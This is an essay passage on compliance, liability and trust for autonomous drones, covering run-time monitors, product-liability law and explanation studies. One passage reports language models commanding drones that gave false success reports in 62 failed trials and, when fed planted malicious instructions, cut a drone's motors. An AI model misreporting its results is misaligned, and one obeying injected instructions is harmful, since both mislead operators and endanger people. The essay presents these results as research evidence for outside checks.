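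For example, the EU rules for low-risk flights include a ceiling of 120 m and, for some drones, a horizontal distance of at least 30 m from uninvolved people. A delivery drone's authorisation would set its own limits, but the arithmetic would be the same. If $h(t)$ is the drone's height at time $t$ and $d(t)$ is its horizontal distance from the nearest uninvolved person, the margins are

$$m_{\text{height}} = \min_t\,(120 - h(t)), \qquad m_{\text{people}} = \min_t\,(d(t) - 30).$$

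A rule that must always hold is scored by its smallest margin during the flight, because one bad moment is enough to break it. If the drone peaks at 112 m, the height margin is +8, so it kept the height rule with 8 m to spare. If it lands on someone, the distance is zero and the margin is −30, so it broke the distance rule.

For an order to reach a place, the margin is the maximum over the flight instead, because the drone only has to get there once. Suppose it has to come within 5 m of the customer's address. If it never gets closer than 900 m, its margin is −895. A flight with several rules gets the lowest of its margins, so keeping perfectly to the required height can't make up for landing on a person.

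*STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses the same measure to plan paths for a multi-rotor drone, since a path with a larger margin can withstand a larger disturbance. It counts a margin of zero as a failure, whereas *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive. A drone at exactly 120 m has presumably obeyed the law, so someone has to decide before the flight how to count a margin of zero.

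The data can be harder to get right than the formula. The European Commission measures height from the closest point of the earth's surface. If the drone logs height above its take-off point, the operator also needs a terrain map. The distance rule is even harder to check because it depends on where people are. In the invented accident, the drone classified the playing field as empty, so a margin calculated from its own detections would have been positive. The recorded landing position and the injured person together prove the breach without an explanation of why the drone landed there.

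### When a breach needs a reason

Suppose two drones with failing batteries land on the same spot, and each injures a person. The first drone's software detected the person but selected the spot because the alternative was to fall onto a busy road. The second drone's software misclassified the person as grass. Both drones have the same flight path and a margin of −30, but an authority might excuse the first landing and ground every drone that uses the second drone's detector.

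American law has an exception that could depend on this difference. The eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* lets a remote pilot in an emergency deviate from any of the federal rules for small drones "to the extent necessary to meet that emergency". The pilot must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. The FAA originally proposed to leave the exception out, according to its discussion of the rule, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency*. It reasoned that an operator could promptly land a small drone without breaking any rule, whereas the drone in the invented accident broke the rule by landing promptly.

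We could try to write the exception as a formula. Let $b(t)$ be the battery charge in per cent, and count anything below 20% as an emergency. "Keep 30 m from people unless there is an emergency" becomes

$$\min_t\,\max\bigl(d(t) - 30,\; 20 - b(t)\bigr).$$

If the battery is at 8% on landing, the second term is +12. The larger of −30 and +12 is +12, so the landing passes even though the drone hit someone. (Only the sign means anything here, since the formula mixes metres with percentage points.)

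The formula leaves out the condition "to the extent necessary", and adding another threshold wouldn't restore it. Whether the landing was necessary depends on where else the drone could have gone, which its flight path doesn't show. An investigator therefore needs to know which other sites were in reach and what the software estimated about each. The planner's stored comparison would provide this without a written explanation, though someone would still have to check whether the battery could have lasted to the farther field.

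The exception also assumes that a pilot chose to deviate. No pilot did so in the invented accident, and the software detected no breach to justify, so a written report would add little to the log. A separate American rule for flights beyond visual line of sight might cover such cases, but *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still under federal review on 3 December.

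### Enforcing limits from outside

A run-time monitor is a separate, simple program that checks the drone's behaviour against fixed limits during flight. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) builds one that detects other aircraft that might interfere with a drone's path. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe three years of building monitors for the German aircraft manufacturer Volocopter. They wrote the rules in a formal language, and a tool generated the monitors from them. They used the monitors on flight logs, in simulation, on aircraft hardware, and in test flights of a cargo drone that can carry 200 kg, though not every monitor was used in flight.

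The rules stayed the same from one stage to the next, and only the code that connected them to each environment changed. This helps with compliance because an authority can examine one set of rules and know that the same set applied in testing and in flight. Baumeister and colleagues list proof of conformity for aviation authorities as one use of a monitor's output.

A monitor can show which rule somebody broke and when. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) replayed the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany. At 21:34:56, one aircraft's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb while they were descending on a controller's instruction. The monitor confirmed the violation five seconds later, when the crew's allowed reaction time had passed. It found the same sequence of events as the official investigation, but this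 agreement is less impressive because the researchers had reconstructed the monitor's input from the investigators' report. The monitor's output didn't explain why the crew followed the controller.

Run-time assurance lets the monitor intervene, not just raise an alert. The classic design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. As *GURU* (2026) summarises it, a complex, unverified component normally has control, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified one when the system nears the edge of its safe range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the aim is to limit what the learned controller can do, not to make it fully verifiable. This makes run-time assurance an alternative to explanation, because the authority has to understand the limits and the simple component, but not the complex one.

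*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a related method on an F-16 fighter jet. This method corrects commands instead of switching controllers. For about 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll the jet through a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace. The software replaced the pilot's commands with much gentler ones, and the jet kept flying parallel to the boundary. Correcting the commands didn't require an explanation of why the pilot gave them, and it wouldn't require one for a neural network's commands either.

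Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, offer the most direct comparison between outside limits and a machine's own account. They had language models on the ground command drones through a server that checked every command. In 110 simulated trials, they told a model to send the drone to a point 50 km away, outside its geofence. The models declined in 48 trials, and the server blocked the command in the other 62. When they flew the mission through a different server with no geofence, the drone left its permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

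A safeguard that depended on the model's own answer did worse. To confirm a dangerous command, the model had to return a one-time code sent by the server. Some models that were following a malicious instruction planted in their input returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors.

The models' mission reports were also unreliable. Of 1,037 scored trials, including 27 real flights in netted cages, 124 failed, and in 62 of these the model reported success to the operator. One report described the mission as complete while giving the drone's position as 1,209 m from the launch point. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore judged every flight from its records. The models were not on board the aircraft, and the researchers wrote and ran all the tests themselves, but the results are still good evidence that an operator shouldn't use a model's report as proof of compliance.

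Outside limits work best when the monitor can measure what it needs simply and reliably. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. A monitor needs only the drone's position to enforce a geofence. To enforce a minimum distance from people, it has to detect them, which is the task the maker needed a neural network for. If the monitor uses the same detector as the planner, and that detector misses people on the playing field, the monitor will miss them too.

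Run-time assurance also needs a safe action to fall back on. The F-16 could turn away from the boundary, but a drone that is running out of battery has to come down somewhere. Ramos Silva and Burke set some of their real drones to land if the link or the battery failed. That is sensible inside a netted cage, but on a playing field the same setting could cause the invented accident.

### Checking a drone against its own declaration

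A monitor can compare what a drone does with what its operator or maker said it would do, instead of with limits set by an authority. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) proposes this for two drones that work together. Each shares a digital twin, an abstract model of itself that receives live data. The twin in the paper's example is a finite-state machine, a list of possible states with rules for moving between them. Its 23 states include emergency braking, changing lanes and keeping a safe distance.

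One safety rule requires a drone to stay at least 40 m from other drones. The drone's twin broadcasts its predicted positions, and the partner compares the drone's actual behaviour with what the twin declared. If the twin declared a distance of at least 40 m and the drone comes as close as 35 m, its margin is −5 m. The partner can then slow down, stop or keep away. Over time, drones can also share their experiences, so that each has a reputation among drones that have not met it.

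Iqbal and colleagues worked through the example on paper and left an evaluation with real run-time checks for later. Their proposal shows what such a check would involve, but not whether it would catch dangerous behaviour or raise too many false alarms.

The twin is also a kind of explanation, given before the flight in a form that a machine can check. It is probably more useful than an explanation given afterwards, because checks against it can show that the drone departed from it. But a match proves only that the drone behaved as declared. If the declared behaviour is to land on the nearest ground that the detector classifies as clear, the drone in the invented accident complied with its declaration.

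### When the rule itself is the problem

Ramos Silva and Burke's simplest mission was to climb to 20 m, hold for about ten seconds and land. All 110 main trials passed when the score covered only the height and the landing. But the holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 lasted between 8 and 12 seconds. When the score also included the hold, the number of models that passed at least 90% of routine missions on one autopilot fell from eight of eleven to one. The flights and logs were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers defined "about ten seconds."

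The person who gives a drone an order has to settle what it means, and the drone's explanations can't do that for them. In its guidance in *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions*, EASA notes that operators usually find it easier to ensure compliance when conditions are "unambiguous and not open to interpretation". Some legal terms are hard to make unambiguous. For example, the European Commission defines an assembly of people as a gathering so dense that people can't move away. A camera can count people, but it can't directly measure whether they could move away. An operator could instead set a limit such as two people per square metre, but the log would then show that the drone kept to that limit, which doesn't guarantee that it complied with the law.

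A drone can also meet a limit without serving the limit's purpose. In 23 of the 62 false reports of success, the server had given the model a true message that was easy to misread. Most often it returned "success" when it accepted a command to move, before the drone moved. A delivery rule can fail in a similar way. Suppose the drone must release a parcel within 5 m of an address, and it leaves the parcel on a roof 2 m away. The margin is +3 m, but the customer can't reach the parcel. Knowing why the parcel ended up there helps to choose a fix. If the planner chose the roof because it was the flattest surface in range, the drone will probably do the same at the next house, whereas a gust of wind would call for a different fix.

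Sometimes the goals conflict. Under the European Commission's rules, a remote pilot must keep to the authorised limits but also stop a flight that may put people at risk. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses a live simulation of a warehouse to weigh compliance against other goals. It looks for Pareto-efficient options, meaning no alternative is better on one goal without being worse on another. This would not have helped the drone choose a landing site, because all three of the planner's options were Pareto-efficient. Returning to base had the lowest estimated chance of hitting someone, the playing field had the lowest chance of falling short, and the farther field was between them on both, so the choice still depended on the weights.

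The rules or the monitor can also contain mistakes that a flight log doesn't reveal. Baumeister and colleagues introduce their language with an example that raises an alert if a drone's average altitude over the last minute exceeds 300. If someone copied this design for a 120 m ceiling, a drone could spend half a minute at 100 m and half a minute at 130 m without an alert, because the average is 115 m. The example also substitutes zero when it has no average to report, so a drone with a failed altimeter could appear to be on the ground.

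Real monitors have had faults too. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) found that a drone monitor could divide by zero. The monitor's specification relied on an unstated assumption about its input. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their own altitude check could have hidden a geofence breach, and they fixed the check.

A missing rule is harder to find. If nobody wrote a rule about playing fields, there is no margin to calculate, and the log will show that the drone kept every rule it had. Designers should look for such gaps before the flight. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) lists questions for them, such as which decisions a drone should be able to make alone and what limits safety or regulation places on those decisions. In the invented case, a designer could have asked where the drone may land if it loses both its link and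 its battery.

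## Do explanations help to settle who pays and who is blamed after an accident?

A lawyer will probably ask that question after an accident if no designer asked it before the flight. The drone itself can't be sued, because it has no money and no legal standing. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission saw no need to give autonomous machines legal standing. It thought the risk generally belongs to some person or company, even when a fully autonomous machine does the harm.

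Hartmann, Jueptner and colleagues (2022) work through an accident under English and German law in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties*. An autonomous drone inspecting a bridge hits the structure, falls and seriously injures a passer-by. The operator is fully qualified and has permission for the flight. The drone meets every rule and carries state-of-the-art obstacle-avoidance technology. The passer-by has medical bills, although nobody has done anything obviously wrong.

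An injured person in this position has three main routes to compensation:

| Route | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Must the victim show why the drone came down there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (negligence) | Anyone whose carelessness caused the injury | A duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused | Often |
| Strict liability for aircraft | The owner (England) or keeper (Germany) | That the aircraft caused the injury | No |
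| Product liability | The maker | A defect, and an injury that the defect caused | Usually, though new EU rules relax this |

### Proving that someone was careless

An operator can follow every aviation rule and still be negligent. The victim has to show that the operator fell short of the care it owed them. Earlier cases establish that duty for car drivers, but there is very little precedent for autonomous drones, so English courts would have to extend older cases by analogy. Hartmann and colleagues find it hard to predict what the courts would require. The German standard is how a "conscientious and considerate" person would have behaved, which leaves much the same question open.

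How much the victim has to explain depends on which act they claim was careless. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't charge a drone correctly, so it runs out of power and falls on a passer-by. A record of the battery's charge at take-off would prove most of that claim without anyone having to examine the software.

In the invented accident, the victim might instead argue that one person can't safely oversee 20 drones. The staff roster would prove the ratio, but the claim could still fail because the link had dropped, so a second overseer couldn't have reached the drone either. A second overseer could have helped only if the battery was already failing several minutes earlier, while the link still worked, and the log would show whether it was.

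It is much harder to prove that the maker tested its detector carelessly. The victim would have to show that a careful developer would have tested it on people lying on grass, that those tests would have revealed the problem, and that a better detector would have prevented the injury.

On the last point, English courts generally ask whether the injury would have happened without the breach (the "but for" test). A counterfactual explanation has the same form, and the planner's threshold of 0.09 nearly settles the question, because the drone would have gone to the farther field if the estimate had been above it. The other two points concern what engineers did months before the flight. Evidence of that can't come from the drone, but it might be in the maker's test records and emails.

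### Making the owner pay regardless of fault

In England, the person on the playing field probably wouldn't need any of this. Section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage it causes to people or property on the ground "while in flight, taking off or landing". The victim doesn't have to prove negligence or intent. The rule essentially copies one from 1920. Hartmann and colleagues knew of no case that applied it to a drone, but had little doubt that a drone counts as an aircraft, whether or not anyone is piloting it. Mistakes in the software's training data wouldn't change the owner's liability.

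The victim therefore has to prove that they were hurt, that this drone hurt them, and who owned it. Ownership can be awkward to prove, because the UK registers a drone's operator and the owner may be a different company. If the owner leases out a drone without a crew for more than 14 days, the company that hired it is liable instead.

Leloudas and Bulut, in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*, describe the drone owner's liability as unlimited and almost absolute. Even a hijacking or a cyberattack is no defence. The owner can only argue that the victim was careless too. For example, if the drone sounded a siren and the person stayed to film the landing, a court might reduce the payment. The owner would want a log to show that the siren worked.

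German law makes the *Halter* (keeper) liable, meaning whoever controls the aircraft's use and benefits from it. The keeper has to pay even if lightning brought the drone down. Unlike the English rule, the German one has caps. For aircraft under 500 kg, the general limit is 750,000 Special Drawing Rights, an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund. Compensation for bodily harm also has a limit of €600,000, or €36,000 a year if it is paid regularly for lost ability to work.

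The caps can make an explanation important again, especially for the people with the worst injuries. Suppose the victim is 25, will never work again, and has losses of €2 million. Strict liability under German law would pay at most €600,000 as a lump sum. To get the other €1.4 million, the victim could use the ordinary fault rules in the German Civil Code, which have no cap, but would then have to find out what went wrong and prove that someone was careless.

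Both countries require commercial operators to carry insurance, so an insurer will usually pay. Hartmann and colleagues still consider the English rule harsh on operators. An operator that can't override the drone's software depends entirely on the companies that made it, who have less reason to improve the software if someone else pays for its mistakes.

### Proving that the drone was defective

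The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets a victim claim from the maker without proving carelessness, but the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if its safety is not what "persons generally are entitled to expect".

Proving that a delivery drone was defective may be hard, even though nobody expects one to land on them. In *Gee v DePuy*, a 2018 case about hip implants, an English court held that a product's inherent tendency to cause harm is not automatically a defect. The drone maker could therefore argue that every detector sometimes misses a person and that its own is as good as any other.

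The court would then need something to compare the detector with. Leloudas and Bulut discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Jean-Sébastien Borghetti to compare an algorithm with other algorithms instead of with a human. They doubt that experts could make this comparison reliably, because "non-deterministic" algorithms may give different outputs for the same data.

That worry seems overstated for a detector that no longer learns once it is in use. Such a network normally gives the same or nearly the same output each time it processes the same image. Experts could run it and a competitor's detector on several thousand pictures of people lying on grass. If it missed 12% of them and the competitor's missed 2%, the victim would have good evidence of a design defect, even if nobody could explain any of the misses. The worry is more serious for a system that keeps learning after the sale, since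 the version that caused the accident may no longer exist.

The detector is hard to obtain because the maker controls the code and data. Expert witnesses are also expensive, so a bystander with a broken arm might spend more on proving the defect than the injury is worth in damages.

Software updates cause another difficulty, because the 1987 Act covers only defects that existed when the maker supplied the product. If the maker updated the detector two months before the accident, and only the new version failed on people lying down, the drone had no such defect when the maker sold it. English courts also haven't decided whether a downloaded update is itself a "product" under the Act. In a 1996 case about different legislation, the Court of Appeal treated a computer disk as goods but not the program alone. An accurate explanation that traced the accident to the update could therefore help the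 maker to escape liability.

Leloudas and Bulut want the UK to reform the Act, partly because they think product failures now cause most drone accidents. Their figures don't clearly show this. Of the 54 drone incidents that the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) recorded in 2024, 14 were system or component failures and 12 were lost data links, which together make 48%. Another 24 were losses of control in flight, a category that mixes technical faults with operators' mistakes. A lost link can also be partly the operator's fault, for example if it chose a route with poor coverage. But the case for reform doesn't depend on the exact share, because the gap for software updates exists either way.

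### What the EU's new directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on which the British Act is based. It covers software, including AI, whether supplied with a device or separately. Makers also become liable for some defects that arise after the sale but are within their control, such as a faulty update, a missing safety update, or the failure of a connected service that the drone needs.

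The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text started a day later and had to be corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Most drones in service today predate the new rules and will stay under the old ones. Since the directive treats an update as a product, a court may have to decide what happens when an old drone gets a faulty new update.

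A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the maker must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the maker does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Courts must also be able to order the maker to present this evidence in an accessible and understandable way, where that is appropriate and proportionate. Reed Smith notes that a company may have to compile or classify its evidence instead of handing over documents as they are. This comes close to giving the company, though not the drone, a legal duty to explain. A maker that delivered 40 gigabytes of raw logs might have to add a readable account of them. The claimant's experts should still ask for the raw logs, because the defendant prepares the account.

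The second change is a set of presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut. The court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The invented accident might not meet either condition. The battery failure looks like a malfunction, but the maker could argue that the landing was what the software was designed to do in that situation.

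A third presumption, which fits better, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then only has to show that these are likely. Mondaq's *Defective by design* gives the example of someone injured by an AI system, who should not have to explain precisely how the system works. Freshfields' *Product risks today* calls the provision "remarkably claimant-friendly" and warns that courts may use it to skip evidence they would otherwise have to hear.

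The person on the playing field might then need to show little more than that the drone came down on them in daylight, on open ground, with a working camera. The maker would then need an explanation more than the victim does. Leloudas and Bulut expect makers to rebut the presumption by showing that they made their best efforts to build a safe system. That might not be enough, since the liability doesn't depend on fault. The maker would do better with a replay showing that the detector worked properly and that the operator had fitted a worn-out battery.

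A weakness of the disclosure rule is that it covers only evidence the maker has, so a maker whose recorder kept no images has none to disclose. But that maker also has no images to defend itself with if the court presumes a defect. How a maker weighs the two may depend on how confident it is in its detector.

Another defence still open to the maker is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It would be weak here, because a fairly ordinary test with people lying on grass would have revealed the problem. The defence could matter more for software that keeps learning. Leloudas and Bulut ask whether a maker should be able to call a fault undiscoverable after choosing to build a system whose behaviour it couldn't predict.

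EU countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

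These delays affect victims, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. Someone injured by a new drone in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while. National laws also differ. Finland and Sweden, for instance, have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

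None of this helps a victim who sues the operator for negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm, but it formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Leloudas and Bulut report that several member states thought national law could handle such cases, and that businesses feared additional liability would hold back innovation.

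In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, a victim has more help in proving that a drone was defective than in proving that its operator was careless.

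### Dividing the loss between the companies

Suppose the injured person claims £400,000 under section 76, and the insurer of the operator, which owns the drone, pays. The victim no longer needs to know why the drone landed on the playing field, but the insurer does if it wants to recover any of the money.

The planner's three counterfactuals suggest different people to question. If the battery estimate was wrong because the operator had skipped maintenance, the operator should probably bear the loss. If the detector was at fault, the insurer would try to recover the loss from the drone's maker, which might then try to recover it from the detector's supplier. If the planner gave too little weight to the risk of landing on people, it matters who set that weight. The operator may have changed it, or may have left the maker's default in place without knowing it existed.

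A supplier may also need an explanation to defend itself. Under the new directive, the maker of a component is not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's maker. If the detector's manual warned against using its scores to choose landing sites, and the drone maker used them that way anyway, the supplier would want a record of the score its detector produced and of what the planner did with it to support this defence. A general account of the flight that left out this step would not help the supplier.

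In practice the insurer may not investigate the accident. Leloudas and Bulut point out that an owner's claim against the maker falls outside the strict product liability rules, and that the contract between them may limit what the maker has to pay. If the contract capped the maker's liability at £15,000, it would make no sense to spend £50,000 on experts to find out what happened. The victim would have the money, the operator's premium would rise, and other drones would keep flying with the same detector. Leloudas and Bulut's main objection to relying on section 76 is that it compensates the victim without anyone having to examine the product.

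Companies can also agree in advance on how to split losses, say 60% for the maker and 40% for the operator, whatever the cause. That would save a lot of money on lawyers and be reasonable for small claims such as broken windows. It is less attractive for injuries, because neither company would gain much by proving that the other's mistake caused them, so the mistake could happen again.

### Why safety investigators don't assign blame

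Aviation has a separate process for finding out what went wrong. Under Annex 13 to the 1944 convention on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. EU law takes the same approach in Regulation 996/2010, which the UK kept after Brexit.

One reason to keep investigation separate from blame is that an engineer who skipped a test is more likely to admit it to an investigator who can't punish anyone. The other is that deciding who to blame is a poor way to find out what needs fixing. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) gives an imaginary example in which a mapping drone's battery runs down in cold weather and the drone falls. A supervisor questions the operator and the drone, and finds that the battery check before the mission ignored temperature, probably because the drone had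 come from a warm country. The operator then sends every drone a corrected check. Blaming the operator for launching in the cold wouldn't have fixed the other drones.

An investigator can also list causes for which nobody is legally at fault. For the invented accident, the list might include an ageing battery, test images that showed nobody lying down, and the lack of any rule about playing fields. A court has to decide something narrower, such as whether the maker breached a duty to this victim. A lawyer who presents one item from the list as *the* cause is using the report to support more than its authors intended.

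Countries differ on whether courts may use such reports. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the English Court of Appeal allowed the family of a man killed in a plane crash to rely on the AAIB's report in a claim against the pilot, and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from civil claims for damages, although the parties can use factual material that its investigators collected. The EU regulation protects witness statements and some other records, but the competent authority can order their release if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

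The overseer and the engineers may tell investigators less if they fear a lawsuit. This concern doesn't apply to existing flight logs, the most important evidence after an unsupervised flight, because their contents are the same whoever reads them. It would therefore make sense to protect people's statements to investigators but give both sides in a lawsuit the raw flight data. A maker that expects to hand over its logs may choose to record less, but regulators can prevent this by requiring a minimum set of records.

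The injured person also can't count on an investigation. According to Leloudas and Bulut, the British reporting rules for investigations cover drone accidents that cause death, serious injury or major structural damage, and near misses that could easily have become accidents. If the drone only bruised someone, the AAIB might never look at it. Only the companies involved and their insurers would then have a reason to find out what happened.

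### Who gets the blame outside court

A fire chief or delivery company manager doesn't wait for a court judgment before deciding who was at fault. In an interview for the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the computer scientist Sebastiano Panichella said that responsibility usually falls on a user who misused the system, or on the manufacturer if the design was poor. The person overseeing the 20 drones in the invented accident fits neither description, but is the easiest to find.

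In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human who had little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand. They handled it badly and the aircraft stalled. Elish argued that the focus on pilot error hid the role of automation, which gives pilots less practice at flying by hand. The pilots did make serious mistakes, so they deserved some of the blame, but too much of it fell on them. The invented accident is a purer example of misplaced blame, because the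 overseer could do nothing after the link dropped.

Case histories can't show how common this is. A small survey of fire service staff, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), offers a little evidence. Of its 34 participants, 18 held the crew on board an autonomous ambulance primarily responsible under both of the driving conditions they considered, even though they were judging people in much the same line of work. They may have been right, since a crew on board may well be able to intervene. The survey was also about ambulances, not drones.

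In *Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting*, Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues (2025) studied the question using two field trials of firefighting drones. They analysed the trials with a framework by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability in much the same way as the definition given earlier, but he explicitly requires those who are accountable to explain and justify their conduct.

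The trials revealed substantial uncertainty about who was accountable once a fire service deployed the drones. Katsiuba and colleagues traced it to two problems. People were unsure where the drone belonged in the hierarchy, which confused them about who should answer for what. The new ways people and drones interacted also raised separate questions about accountability.

*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) describes a drone system that firefighters interact with through sound, lights and a screen. Suppose a drone's loudspeaker tells a crew to leave a building, an order that normally comes from an officer. If the crew obeys and someone inside dies, people could blame the crew for leaving, the commander for not overruling the drone, or whoever launched it. If the crew stays and a firefighter dies, people could blame the crew for ignoring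 a warning.

An explanation of why the drone gave the warning, such as a rise in roof temperature, would help people judge whether the warning was sensible. It wouldn't settle whether the crew had to obey, because the fire service has to decide that before it uses the drone, so Katsiuba and colleagues offer recommendations to the organisations that deploy drones. Their study shows confusion about accountability during trials, but it doesn't show whom people would blame after a death.

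Records can protect the overseer of the delivery drones from blame, but they can also make the overseer look at fault unfairly. A log of the exact second the link dropped would show that the overseer couldn't have stopped the landing. But suppose the drone sent a low-battery alert 40 seconds earlier, and the log reads "overseer alerted, no response". That entry could be accurate and still be unfair if six other drones sent alerts in the same minute and the screen showed this one last. To judge the overseer fairly, an investigator would need to know what alerts all 20 drones sent, the order in which the screen displayed them, and who decided that one person could handle that many drones.

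## Do explanations make operators and the public trust drones, and trust them rightly?

The overseer in that example also has to decide how much to trust the drones on each alert. An overseer who trusts them too readily will miss their mistakes, while one who doubts every alert will be checking healthy drones when another gets into trouble.

Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. An operator who trusts a good drone because it looks solid is right by luck, and would also trust a bad drone with the same casing. Rezaei Khavas, Majdi and colleagues (2025) found that a drone's appearance does influence how much people trust it.

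Trust is hard to observe, so experiments usually measure reliance, or how often people do what the system suggests. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, a 2020 experiment, illustrates well-calibrated trust. Participants looked for potholes along a road, either by inspecting images themselves or by leaving the job to a simulated drone. The instructions gave 75% as the average success rate of manual inspection and warned that the drone's reliability could vary with the weather and sunshine. Someone of average skill should therefore use the drone when it is more than 75% reliable and inspect the images themselves otherwise.

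An explanation that made people use the drone more in all weather would raise their trust, but it would help them only on days when the drone performs well. To improve the calibration of their trust, the explanation has to help them tell those days from the days when the drone performs badly.

### Checking alerts about cyberattacks

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The study split 57 people evenly into three groups. All had experience with AI, but not necessarily with drones. Everyone checked the same 20 alerts. The detector was right on 14 of them and wrong on the other six.

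One group saw only the detector's verdicts. Another had a dashboard with SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs to see how the verdict changed. The last group could ask a language model about the same evidence and get answers in plain English. Participants made a decision before and after using their interface, so the researchers could see who changed their mind and whether they should have.

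| Average share of cases in which people... | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| switched to the detector's correct verdict after a wrong first answer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| made the correct final decision | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Explanations made people more accurate, but someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have been right on 14 of the 20 alerts, or 70%. The chat group did about as well, and the dashboard group did slightly better.

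If each decision was simply to accept or reject a verdict, we estimate that the group without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the 6 wrong ones. The dashboard group accepted about 13.0 and 4.2, and the chat group about 13.0 and 4.8. So the explanations improved decisions by leading people to accept more correct verdicts, but did not make them any better at rejecting wrong ones.

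More worryingly, the third row of the table shows that people who had seen that the detector was wrong often gave up their correct answer after using the dashboard, and nearly always did after using the chat. The dashboard apparently also helped some people reject wrong verdicts they had accepted at first, which would explain why the group's total didn't rise. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the detector's verdicts easier to accept without checking the data.

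That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence that chat is worse than a dashboard. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once. With 19 people per group and widely spread scores, the gap between 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with chat could easily be chance. The drop from 0.57 without explanations to 0.11 with chat is much harder to dismiss as chance.

The average trust ratings were 4.23 for chat and 4.20 for the dashboard, so an operator who only asked staff how much they trusted each tool would have seen almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues propose slowing people down, for example by making them match the software's claim to a trend in the data before they can confirm it. They have not tested whether this works.

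The harm from over-reliance depends on how often the software is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues chose alerts so that 30% were wrong. If a detector were wrong once in 100 alerts, people who accepted every alert would be right 99% of the time, but they might be slow to notice if an update made the detector worse.

### Supervising several drones at once

People who checked the alerts could study one case at a time, but someone overseeing several drones has to read explanations while the other drones keep flying.

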